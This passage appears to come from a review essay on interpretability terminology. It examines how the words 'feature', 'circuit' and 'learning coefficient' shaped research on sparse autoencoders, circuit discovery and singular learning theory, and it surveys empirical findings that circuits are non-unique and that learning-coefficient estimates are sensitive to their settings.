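Several groups have adopted the word "latent", though not always consistently. Heap and colleagues define a latent as a single neuron in the autoencoder's hidden layer, and Sun and colleagues define it in a footnote. Leask and colleagues define a latent in their glossary as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data", but they also define "novel latents" there as features in a larger autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose formally define a shared latent, then report the result in their abstract as a percentage of features.

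Others have kept the word "feature", either deliberately or without comment. Ronge and colleagues choose it as the technical term for a unit of the autoencoder. Tian and colleagues write "SAE features" throughout, although they explain that these are learned approximations and not parts of the model. Usage varies in the titles of three papers from October 2026. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has "Feature Reproducibility" in its subtitle, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps "feature" but qualifies it, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes an "Atomic Interpretable Unit". A few papers cannot show how common each term is, but "feature" is clearly still in use.

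The old usage also appears in philosophy. Grindrod considers whether the discovery of "features" undermines holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. If a model had a fixed vocabulary of basic features, it might build the meaning of "king" from parts such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod defends holism against this challenge. The challenge works only if features are the model's own representations, and latents that change with the autoencoder's seed and size are poor candidates for a basic vocabulary.

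There is little sign that the word "feature" kept people from testing the assumption behind it. Bricken and colleagues reported splitting in the same 2023 paper that called the units features. They also compared a trained one-layer model with a random one and found that interpretability scores differed between the two. Fifteen months later, Heap and colleagues got a different result for larger models. Paulo and Belrose tested whether there is a unique set of features, and still used the word in their title. These tests came much sooner after the naming than the test of internal covariate shift did.

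Lewis Smith, a member of the DeepMind team, was already arguing in 2024 that the strong version of the feature hypothesis could be wrong. As with Hubble's "apparent" velocities, the cautious word and the doubts about the theory appeared together, so the change of name also does not show that a more careful word led to more careful tests.

If the old name, "feature", steered research, it most likely did so by influencing what counted as success. For several years researchers competed to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, and Smith and colleagues now recommend much less of this work. Calling every latent a feature makes a better reconstruction sound like a better list of the model's concepts. But anyone who believed that sparse reconstruction recovers the true features would have pursued the same scores whatever the latents were called.

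## Circuits: naming a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour

In research on neural networks, a circuit is a selected part of a network that can reproduce some behaviour, such as adding two numbers, when researchers disable everything else. The usual test shows only that the selected part is sufficient. A different selection might work equally well, just as two autoencoders can rebuild the same activations from different latents. The first systematic study of this possibility seems to date from 2025. Yet the name "circuit" suggests a single device with a boundary and a function, and papers often refer to "the" circuit for a task.

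### From a model to a subgraph

Researchers first represent the model as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The nodes can also be latents of a sparse autoencoder. Each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs and adds its own output to that sum, so an edge runs from every component to every later one. In one common version, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

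Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the steps that most methods share:

1. Choose a task and collect examples of it, each paired with a similar prompt that has a different answer.
2. For each example, score every edge by how much the model's answer changes when that edge carries its value from the other prompt. Faster methods estimate this from gradients.
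3. Average each edge's scores over all the examples.
4. Keep the edges with the highest averages, disable the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

The last measurement is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is usually the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every edge disabled. If the gap is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 with every edge disabled and 2.7 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Researchers commonly look for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that scores at least 0.8. A circuit can score above 1, if its gap is larger than the full model's, or below 0.

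### How the word changed

Neuroscientists had long looked for neural circuits that explain behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to artificial networks and borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. Some of their examples are more like electronic circuits, such as parts of an image classifier that compute AND, OR or XOR over visual features.

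Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, without mentioning a task or a unique mechanism. They tried to read algorithms directly from the weights. One neuron, for example, detects curves. Its strongest positive weights come from simpler curve detectors and are arranged along a curve, so it responds when short pieces of curve line up. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three early claims about cells, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They also thought interpretability resembled the fields Kuhn had described as lacking a paradigm.

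In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined a circuit by what it does. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name, here Mary, a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. They traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To disable the heads outside the circuit, they replaced each one's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information needed for the answer.

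In this study a circuit is a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", which is a stronger claim than the knockout experiment can support by itself. The experiment shows that the 26 heads can do most of the task when the rest of the model supplies only averages. It does not rule out that another set of heads could do the same, or show that the 26 heads form one mechanism.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the attention heads that copy the name to the output, other heads that had barely contributed before took over the copying. They called these heads "backup name movers" and warned that they make it harder to find a complete mechanism. So they tested whether their circuit included every component the model uses for the task (completeness), as well as whether it reproduced the model's behaviour (faithfulness). The circuit failed the hardest completeness test. Many later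 programs chose circuits by faithfulness and size alone.

### Counting the circuits in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) knew of no paper that openly assumed a behaviour has only one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, their paper, lists six whose wording seems to take this for granted, with phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit". The wording is weak evidence, because a writer who has introduced "a circuit", as Wang's title does, will naturally call it "the circuit" from then on.

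The way researchers score their methods is a better sign. Chen, Jin and colleagues point out in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) that some benchmarks compare each result with a single correct circuit chosen in advance, while others reward the smallest circuit that still performs the task. Both approaches make most sense if there is one circuit to find.

To test the assumption, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran its subgraphs as separate networks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates that matched their activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

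They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network, and both matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. In another XOR network of the same size, 4 of 56 possible formulas matched.

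The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

The number of interpretations overstates how much they differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In the first, the output neuron computes "not P", and in the second it computes "Q and not P", where P and Q are the two neurons before it. These formulas differ only when P and Q are both false, which the other gates in that circuit make impossible. The count of 85 circuits doesn't have this problem, although some of those circuits may just be smaller ones with spare connections. Méloux and colleagues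 report that choosing the simplest explanation did not settle the matter.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even simpler example to explain how several circuits can pass the same test. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is "A or B". A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. If a researcher forces B to be 1 while X is 0, the model's output changes to 1, which a circuit containing only A cannot reproduce. Only the circuit with both nodes passes tests like this, so the example does have a correct answer, but faithfulness is too weak a test to find it.

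### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues asked what happens when the examples in a dataset don't share a mechanism. They combined arithmetic with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 5 per cent of edges, and measured their faithfulness on new examples of each task:

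| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, so the tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixed examples does well on both. It is mostly a combination of the other two: 28 per cent of its edges appear in both, 15 per cent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. A researcher who didn't know the examples were mixed would see a faithful circuit and might start looking for the single algorithm it carries out.

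Averaging the scores produces this result. Suppose one edge scores 1 on every arithmetic example and 0 on every entity-binding example, and a second edge does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so both rank above an edge that scores 0.3 on everything, and the program puts them in the same circuit. The program doesn't check whether the examples resemble each other, and it can return only one circuit. Rai and colleagues conclude that the usual workflow assumes a single mechanism without testing for one.

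A single task can also contain a mixture, though a less obvious one than arithmetic and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or whether it was active or passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones, in 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7 neither did. They counted a failure only when the drop in faithfulness was larger than expected from noise.

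The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Faithfulness could fall sharply, as in Qwen2.5 7B, where a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. However, 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mainly describe that task. In another task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways.

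### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Different examples may use different mechanisms, and several circuits can fit the same examples. To look for alternative circuits in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to their search program for reusing edges from an earlier result. On Wang's task they found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges found in either. Over 20 searches, the subgraphs had only 11 edges in common. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, the subgraphs had 20 edges in common.

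Chen and colleagues argue that the model contains many mechanisms for the task and uses them in its normal operation. The evidence doesn't fully support this. Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 results is very strict, because even an edge that each search finds 90 per cent of the time has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in all of them. Also, removing either of the two subgraphs reduced the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, which is roughly chance, even though all but 96 of the other subgraph's edges remained. If the two were independent mechanisms, either should still work without the other, unless those 96 edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes.

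The smallest subgraph they found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to a late attention head, and from that head to the output. By itself it picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. But the head appears to be one that Wang and colleagues had classified as a "negative name mover", because it makes the model less likely to output the names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head should attend equally to every word, and so most strongly suppress the name that appears twice, which is always the wrong answer. If the subgraph works this way, it uses a shortcut that the full model may not rely on. But the shortcut doesn't explain why removing any two of the three edges cuts the full model's accuracy to about 31 per cent, when removing any one hardly affects it.

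More conventional searches are unstable too. One popular program, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and checks the effect. The order in which it visits the heads within each layer has no significance for the model, but ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed that order. Only 174 of the 608 edges it selected appeared in every run. Another method returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

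A more demanding test reduced the variation. Chen and colleagues ran a third program in two ways, first requiring it only to favour the right name, then requiring it to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent under the first requirement and 34 per cent under the second. Some of the alternative circuits therefore exist because choosing between two names is easy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

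### Different circuits, same mechanism

One reply is that different circuits can carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task where a model must continue a repeated sequence of random words. They sorted the words into four groups by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth, mixed condition. They searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

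Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the apparent difference between circuits for rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped by 37 per cent on average, and circuits from repeated searches in the same condition by only 39 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from the search. Edges that appeared in only one condition improved performance in the others almost as much as in their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between word groups also changed the output as expected if the model handles those groups in the same way.

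To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The tests correctly told the two rules apart. On the sequence task, the tests could still have missed very small differences or differences at particular token positions.

This doesn't contradict Rai's results, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the sentences. Both studies suggest that overlap is a poor guide to mechanism. In Rai's experiments, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Testing a circuit on the other condition is better, but success can also mislead, since Rai's mixed circuit would pass on both of its tasks. A failure to transfer is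 therefore more informative than a success. This makes the swapped activations important, because they test the computation without relying on which edges a program selected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that researchers often measure faithfulness on a larger subgraph than the one they report. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. On the connections common to all five conditions, the shortcut raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

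Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. They ask researchers to state what an explanation is for. This is reasonable, but controlling a model can require knowing about the alternative circuits. If someone deletes the name movers to stop GPT-2 from completing Wang's sentences, the backup heads take over, so knowing one sufficient circuit is not enough for that purpose.

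### Why the test came late

The enumeration study came about five years after Olah and colleagues introduced the term "circuit", and more than two years after Wang and colleagues reported backup heads. A lack of tools explains little of this delay, since anyone could have listed the subgraphs of a six-neuron network in 2020. It explains more of the delay for language models, because programs that could repeat a search automatically only became available in 2023.

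Averaging best explains why researchers overlooked different mechanisms within one task. Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences when they traced the heads by hand, before the software existed. But averaging doesn't explain why so few people looked for a second circuit that fitted the same examples. They could have changed the random seed or the names in the prompts and compared the results. The wish for a simple explanation accounts for this better. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit has little reason to keep searching after finding a small one, and benchmarks rewarded that choice. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent explanation. But that preference exists in every field, so it can't by itself explain why this field took five years.

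The name probably mattered less. Chen and colleagues use the term "sheaves", which some of them had helped to introduce in an earlier paper, for subgraphs that still work when all other edges carry zeros. The word doesn't suggest a device with one function, yet the program that introduced it also returned a single subgraph, so the same assumption persisted under a different name. The comparison is rough, because the researchers who introduced the new term already knew the work on circuits. Biologists also have a word, "degeneracy", for different structures that do the same job, so the comparison with living circuits could have prompted the test. Still, "circuit" may have made it easier to go from saying that a subgraph is enough to produce a behaviour to saying that it is responsible for it. The term "sufficient set of edges" would have prompted researchers to ask what other sets there were.

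### Grouping, voting and proofs

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before averaging. Their program groups examples with similar edge scores and finds a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the program mostly kept the two variants apart. In four of the seven, the new circuits also clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping achieved this in two. For the other pairs, the program was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right, because they told the program how many groups to make in these tests and it depends on the same edge scores as the older methods.

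Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn a similar vote into a guarantee. They run a search on many random subsets of the examples, keep components that nearly always appear, reject those that almost never do, and make no decision about the rest. If each run drops an example with probability p, and a decision requires more than a share τ of the votes, then the decision will survive any r changes to the dataset, where

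r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p and τ both at 0.9, r is 4, so at a chosen level of statistical confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to four examples would not affect the decision. In an image classifier's circuit for African crocodiles, the method kept a neuron for teeth and left out one for birds. On language tasks, its circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer edges with the same accuracy or better. But a stable circuit need not be a single mechanism. If half the examples are arithmetic and half are about boxes, changing four of them will probably leave the mixture as it was.

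Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the full model over a continuous range of inputs, or of values for the disabled parts. So far they have done this for fairly small vision models. They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In one example, a circuit of three nodes fails if any one is removed, yet one of the nodes works perfectly by itself. A program that removes one node at a time would stop at three, making every node seem necessary.

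All of these proposals keep the word "circuit". Chen and colleagues want researchers to present each result as one of many possible ways to carry out the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the word for any sparse subgraph that recovers much of a model's performance, and acknowledge that the result depends on the method. Under that definition, faithfulness is enough to call a subgraph a circuit, but a researcher who also claims to have found a mechanism needs further evidence.

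## The learning coefficient: naming a sampling estimate after a theorem

The learning coefficient, written λ, describes how much room there is around the best settings of a model's parameters. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined it in 2001 and proved that it controls how well a model learns from data by Bayesian methods. Nobody can calculate λ for an ordinary large neural network, so since 2023 researchers have estimated it by moving a trained network's parameters at random and measuring how much the loss rises. They often call this estimate a learning coefficient too. Unlike "circuit" or "feature", the name comes with a theorem, but the theorem is about λ. The estimate can differ from λ, and is sometimes negative even though λ never is.

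### Counting near-optimal parameters

Suppose a model's lowest possible loss is zero and we accept any parameters with a loss below ε. These parameters fill some volume V, which shrinks as ε does. Near a minimum, the volume roughly follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The table works this out for three losses with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ | Share of the square at ε = 0.0001 |
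|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε (a disc) | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁² | 4√ε (a strip) | 1/2 | 1% |
| w₁⁴w₂² | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε (a cross) | 1/4 | 19% |

In the second case w₂ has no effect on the loss, so only the width of the strip shrinks. In the third, the loss is zero along both axes and very flat near one of them. For small ε the first term of the area dominates, which gives the exponent 1/4. If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the disc shrinks by a factor of 16, the strip by 4 and the cross by only about 2. (For some losses, such as w₁²w₂², the volume also contains a logarithm of ε, but λ is still the exponent.)

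Steepness does not affect λ. The loss 2w₁² + w₂² is steeper than w₁² + w₂², so its region is a smaller ellipse, but the area is still proportional to ε and λ is still 1. For an ordinary bowl with d parameters, λ is d/2, the highest value it can take. Neural networks usually have lower values because many changes to their parameters do not change their output. A network that computes w₂ × w₁ × x has two parameters, but its output depends only on their product, and its λ is 1/2, the same as for an ordinary bowl with one parameter.

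### What Watanabe proved

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It gives every possible set a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data, and different regions of parameters compete for the total. For n examples, the free energy of the region around a minimum is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the minimum. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most weight. Say one solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, and another has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 20. With 10,000 examples, the first gains 10 from its lower loss but pays about 276 for its higher λ, so the second wins. The first overtakes it at around 390,000 examples. Watanabe's theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner can switch fairly abruptly from one solution to another as data accumulates.

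Watanabe also showed that if the model can represent the true distribution, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. With 1,000 examples, this comes to 0.05 when λ is 50 and 0.005 when λ is 5. The name "learning coefficient" is therefore accurate for λ, which is the coefficient in a learning curve. Algebraic geometers call the same number the "real log canonical threshold", a name unrelated to learning.

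These results are the basis of singular learning theory. A model is "singular" if different parameters can give the same predictions, or if some small changes to the parameters don't affect the predictions to a first approximation. Ordinary statistics gives the wrong answer for such models because it uses d/2 in place of λ.

### From the theorem to the estimate

Calculating λ exactly means finding a change of variables that turns the loss into a simple product, which is usually impractical. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that calculates λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds.

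*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates λ around one trained network, with parameters w*. The method moves the parameters at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), so that higher losses L are less likely. A lower inverse temperature β lets the parameters move further from w*.

The volume law predicts the average loss of this wandering. If the volume grows as ε^λ and each level of loss has the weight e^(−nβε), the average loss above the minimum is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ, so the estimator is

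λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe had shown that, at this temperature, n times the average loss matches the free energy in its leading terms. They also note that λ can be viewed as a heat capacity in the modern sense, since the average energy rises by λ for each unit of temperature.

Several things separate λ̂ from λ:

1. **Finite data and temperature.** The formula is exact only in the limit. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/log(nβ), so raising nβ from 100 to 10,000 only halves it.
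2. **The tether.** To keep the parameters near w*, Lau and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. They conjecture that the result still approaches λ under certain conditions but have not proved it.
3. **The sampler.** Sampling exactly would take too long, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which combines small gradient steps on batches of data with random noise. Steps that are too small tend to make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large can make it too high or crash the program.
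4. **The starting point.** The theory assumes that w* is a minimum, but researchers often apply the estimator to networks that are still training.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that even defining λ near a point requires choosing how large a neighbourhood to consider, and that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower λ but never raise it.

### A slope with no minimum

What the estimator returns away from a minimum is easiest to see on a loss that has no minimum at all. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works through a purely linear loss with gradient g. Write t for nβ and h for the width of the tether, so that a tighter tether has a smaller h. If x is the displacement from the starting point, the calculation goes as follows:

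1. The loss at x is the starting loss plus g·x.
2. The probability of x is proportional to exp(−t g·x − ‖x‖²/2h²). Completing the square turns this into a bell curve of width h, centred at −th²g, which is downhill from the start.
3. The average loss is therefore th²‖g‖² lower than the starting loss.
4. Multiplying by t gives an estimate of −t²h²‖g‖².

With t = 100, h = 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, the sampler centres on a point 0.1 downhill, where the loss is 0.01 lower, so the estimate is −1. A learning coefficient cannot be −1, because the volume of acceptable parameters would then have to grow as the acceptable loss shrank. With the same slope, doubling the width of the tether changes the estimate to −4.

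The same thing happens in real networks. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and applied the estimator after each pass through the training data. The average estimate was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after the first pass, and it became positive only after the ninth.

Lau and colleagues had already warned that estimates could be negative if w* was not near a minimum, or if the sampler moved to a region of lower loss. They discussed this under troubleshooting and advised adjusting the settings. In their experiments on an image classifier, they removed negative estimates and failed runs by hand, and reported that these were too rare to change the curves.

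The name may have influenced what counted as an anomaly. If the quantity were called a "loss response", a negative estimate would be a sign that the network is still on a slope, but a negative learning coefficient must be an error. The name also makes that error easy to notice, because λ is by definition never negative. Positive estimates don't get the same scrutiny, even though a modest positive value can be the sum of a large negative contribution from the slope and a slightly larger positive one from the curvature.

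### Networks with known answers

The best evidence that λ̂ can approximate λ comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. They can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but their losses have the same kind of flat directions as ordinary networks' losses. Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact λ of deep linear networks, and Lau and colleagues found that their own estimates agreed well with these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

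In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) turned the comparison into a benchmark. They generated 100 random problems in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and tried five samplers with a range of step sizes. They scored each estimate by its relative error, (λ̂ − λ)/λ, so an estimate of 110 for a true value of 100 has an error of 0.1.

Every sampler seemed able to reach an average error of zero at some step size. But a significant fraction of runs at those step sizes diverged and returned no estimate when they used plain SGLD, the sampler Lau and colleagues had used. A variant called RMSPropSGLD, which adjusts each parameter's step based on the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked pairs of the larger networks correctly more often, which matters because researchers mostly use the estimates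 to compare networks.

An average error of zero is only partly reassuring, because a researcher with an ordinary network doesn't know the true learning coefficient and can't use it to choose the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland see an advantage in RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When the steps are too large, its estimates suddenly exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude.

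The benchmark also starts every sampler at an exact solution, so it tests the sampler and the tether but not what happens during training. Lau and colleagues repeated their comparison on linear networks trained in the ordinary way and found no loss of accuracy. This second test is closer to practice, but it only used networks that had finished training.

No theorem explains why the samplers work even this well. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual proofs of convergence assume the gradient grows no faster than the distance from the centre, which is false for linear networks with more than one layer. When the gradient grows faster, the steps can diverge. For example, the loss w⁴ has gradient 4w³, so a gradient step of size 0.01 from w = 10 lands at −30, and the next lands at 1,050. In practice the sampler often stays close enough to the centre to avoid this, but why it does so is an open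 problem.

There is less evidence for other kinds of networks. *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports estimates within a factor of two of the theoretical value for networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons that learned modular arithmetic. But *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that a fixed set of sampler settings did not transfer between models. For one small network, those settings gave an estimate of 157 ± 57, where calibrated settings had given 116.7 ± 2.2. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, and no calibration corrected it.

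### Marking the stages of training

Researchers also use the estimate to divide training into stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked it in a model with about 3 million parameters, built as a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. They placed the stage boundaries at turning points in the curve, then compared the stages with separate measures of what the model was doing.

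The estimate rose by 26.4 in the first 900 training steps, while the model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. It rose by another 22.5 by step 6,500, as the model learned common longer phrases. It then dipped by 1.6 and rose by 8.6 while a circuit for continuing repeated sequences formed. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

The loss fell in every stage, so the estimate contains information that the loss curve does not. This was clearer in a second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Its estimate dropped by 12.3 and then by 44.1 while its loss kept falling. Hoogland and colleagues tried standard measures of curvature on this model and found no clear boundaries between stages.

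These results are good evidence that the estimate is useful, but weaker evidence that it measures λ. The networks were still training, so part of the curve could come from the slope, and a number can mark stages reliably even if it doesn't measure λ. Hoogland and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

A test on toy networks, posted on a forum in 2026, was less encouraging. Of 20 networks trained with different seeds, only about a quarter showed the clean jump in internal structure that the textbook account describes. In those networks, the estimate was higher at the jump than at random points. But it drifted about three times as much in networks trained on denser data, where no such structure formed. Changing the data changes the whole loss, so the difference in drift does not count against λ itself, but it does mean that researchers cannot infer from drift alone that a circuit is forming.

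### How much the settings matter

Toru Imai proposed another route to λ in 2019, using the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average:

λ̂ = t² × variance of the sampled losses

This version has the advantage of not needing the loss at the minimum, which is unknown during training. But the slope still affects the estimate. On Cai's linear loss it gives +t²h²‖g‖², or +1 with the same numbers as before, which is as wrong as −1 but looks plausible.

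Another problem with the variance is that the measured loss differs slightly from batch to batch, even when the parameters stay the same. These errors tend to cancel in an average, but they increase the variance. To correct for this, Cai evaluated the loss on many batches at each point, measured how much the results differed, and subtracted that contribution from the variance.

At epoch 40 of the digit experiment, noise accounted for 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Anyone who read the curve as the network's complexity would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two estimates.

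The choice of baseline can also reverse the trend. Over the same epochs, Lau's estimator, which subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, rose from 253 to 373. When Cai instead subtracted the lowest loss the sampler found, the result fell from 117 to 91.

The width of the tether matters even more. At epoch 100, Cai's corrected estimate was 70 at half the standard width, 228 at the standard width, 564 at double and 894 at quadruple. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. But when Cai subtracted the part of the sampled losses that a straight slope would produce, the rise remained in only two of the five networks at the standard width. Cai therefore treats the curve as a diagnostic for a stated width.

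### Breadth, sensitivity or λ?

The same number has at least two other plausible interpretations. It might measure how broad the basin around the network is, or how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the parameters. Lau and colleagues acknowledge both. They write that, apart from its scaling, the estimator can be viewed as an existing type of flatness measure with an unusual choice of random changes to the parameters. When the changes are ordinary Gaussian ones, that measure is roughly half their variance times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions.

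Cai's formulas show when each interpretation applies. With a tight tether, the random changes are nearly Gaussian and the estimate depends on the slope and the curvature. With a wider tether, the loss itself limits how far the parameters wander, and at a proper minimum the estimate approaches λ. Applying the formula to two bowls that both have a λ of 1, with t = 100, gives these values:

| Width of tether, h | w₁² + w₂² | 2w₁² + w₂² |
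|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The steeper bowl's score is almost 50% higher in the first row, as it should be for a measure of sensitivity, but the two scores are nearly equal in the last row.

One way to separate λ from sensitivity is therefore to widen the tether and see whether the estimate levels off. In a toy example with a λ of 1/2, Cai's corrected estimate stayed near 0.45 for every width from 1 to 50. In the digit networks it did not level off, rising about 13-fold when the width increased eightfold. This matches neither λ, which would not have changed, nor a pure slope, which would have given a 64-fold increase. Part of the change may come from the sampler, since Cai kept its step size fixed.

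Rescaling the network is another test. In a network with ReLU units, one can multiply the weights into a unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing what the network computes. This generally changes the network's sensitivity to random weight changes of a fixed size, but it doesn't change λ. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same and describe an experiment that checks whether the estimate does too. Cai cautions that a probe with a finite width still depends on the choice of parameterization.

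Separating λ from breadth requires lowering the temperature. The shallow bowl 0.0001 × (w₁² + w₂²) has an area of 3.14 below a loss of 0.0001, compared with 0.76 for w₁⁴w₂². Below a loss of 0.00000001, the bowl's area is only 0.0003, while the other loss still has 0.08. Which of the two is broader therefore depends on the cut-off, but their ranking by exponent stays the same.

### Does the theorem apply to gradient descent?

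A perfect estimate of λ would not settle the dispute about what it means for neural networks. λ describes the shape of the loss, which does not depend on the training method. But Watanabe's results about learning concern a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameters at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start and may never reach the region a Bayesian learner would favour. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) acknowledges that, a priori, there is "little reason to expect such methods to prefer singular solutions".

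The same paper offers a possible reason. It finds that when SGLD is used for training, noise pulls the parameters towards more singular regions, and does so more strongly as they get closer. The theory concerns training with deliberately added noise and requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU.

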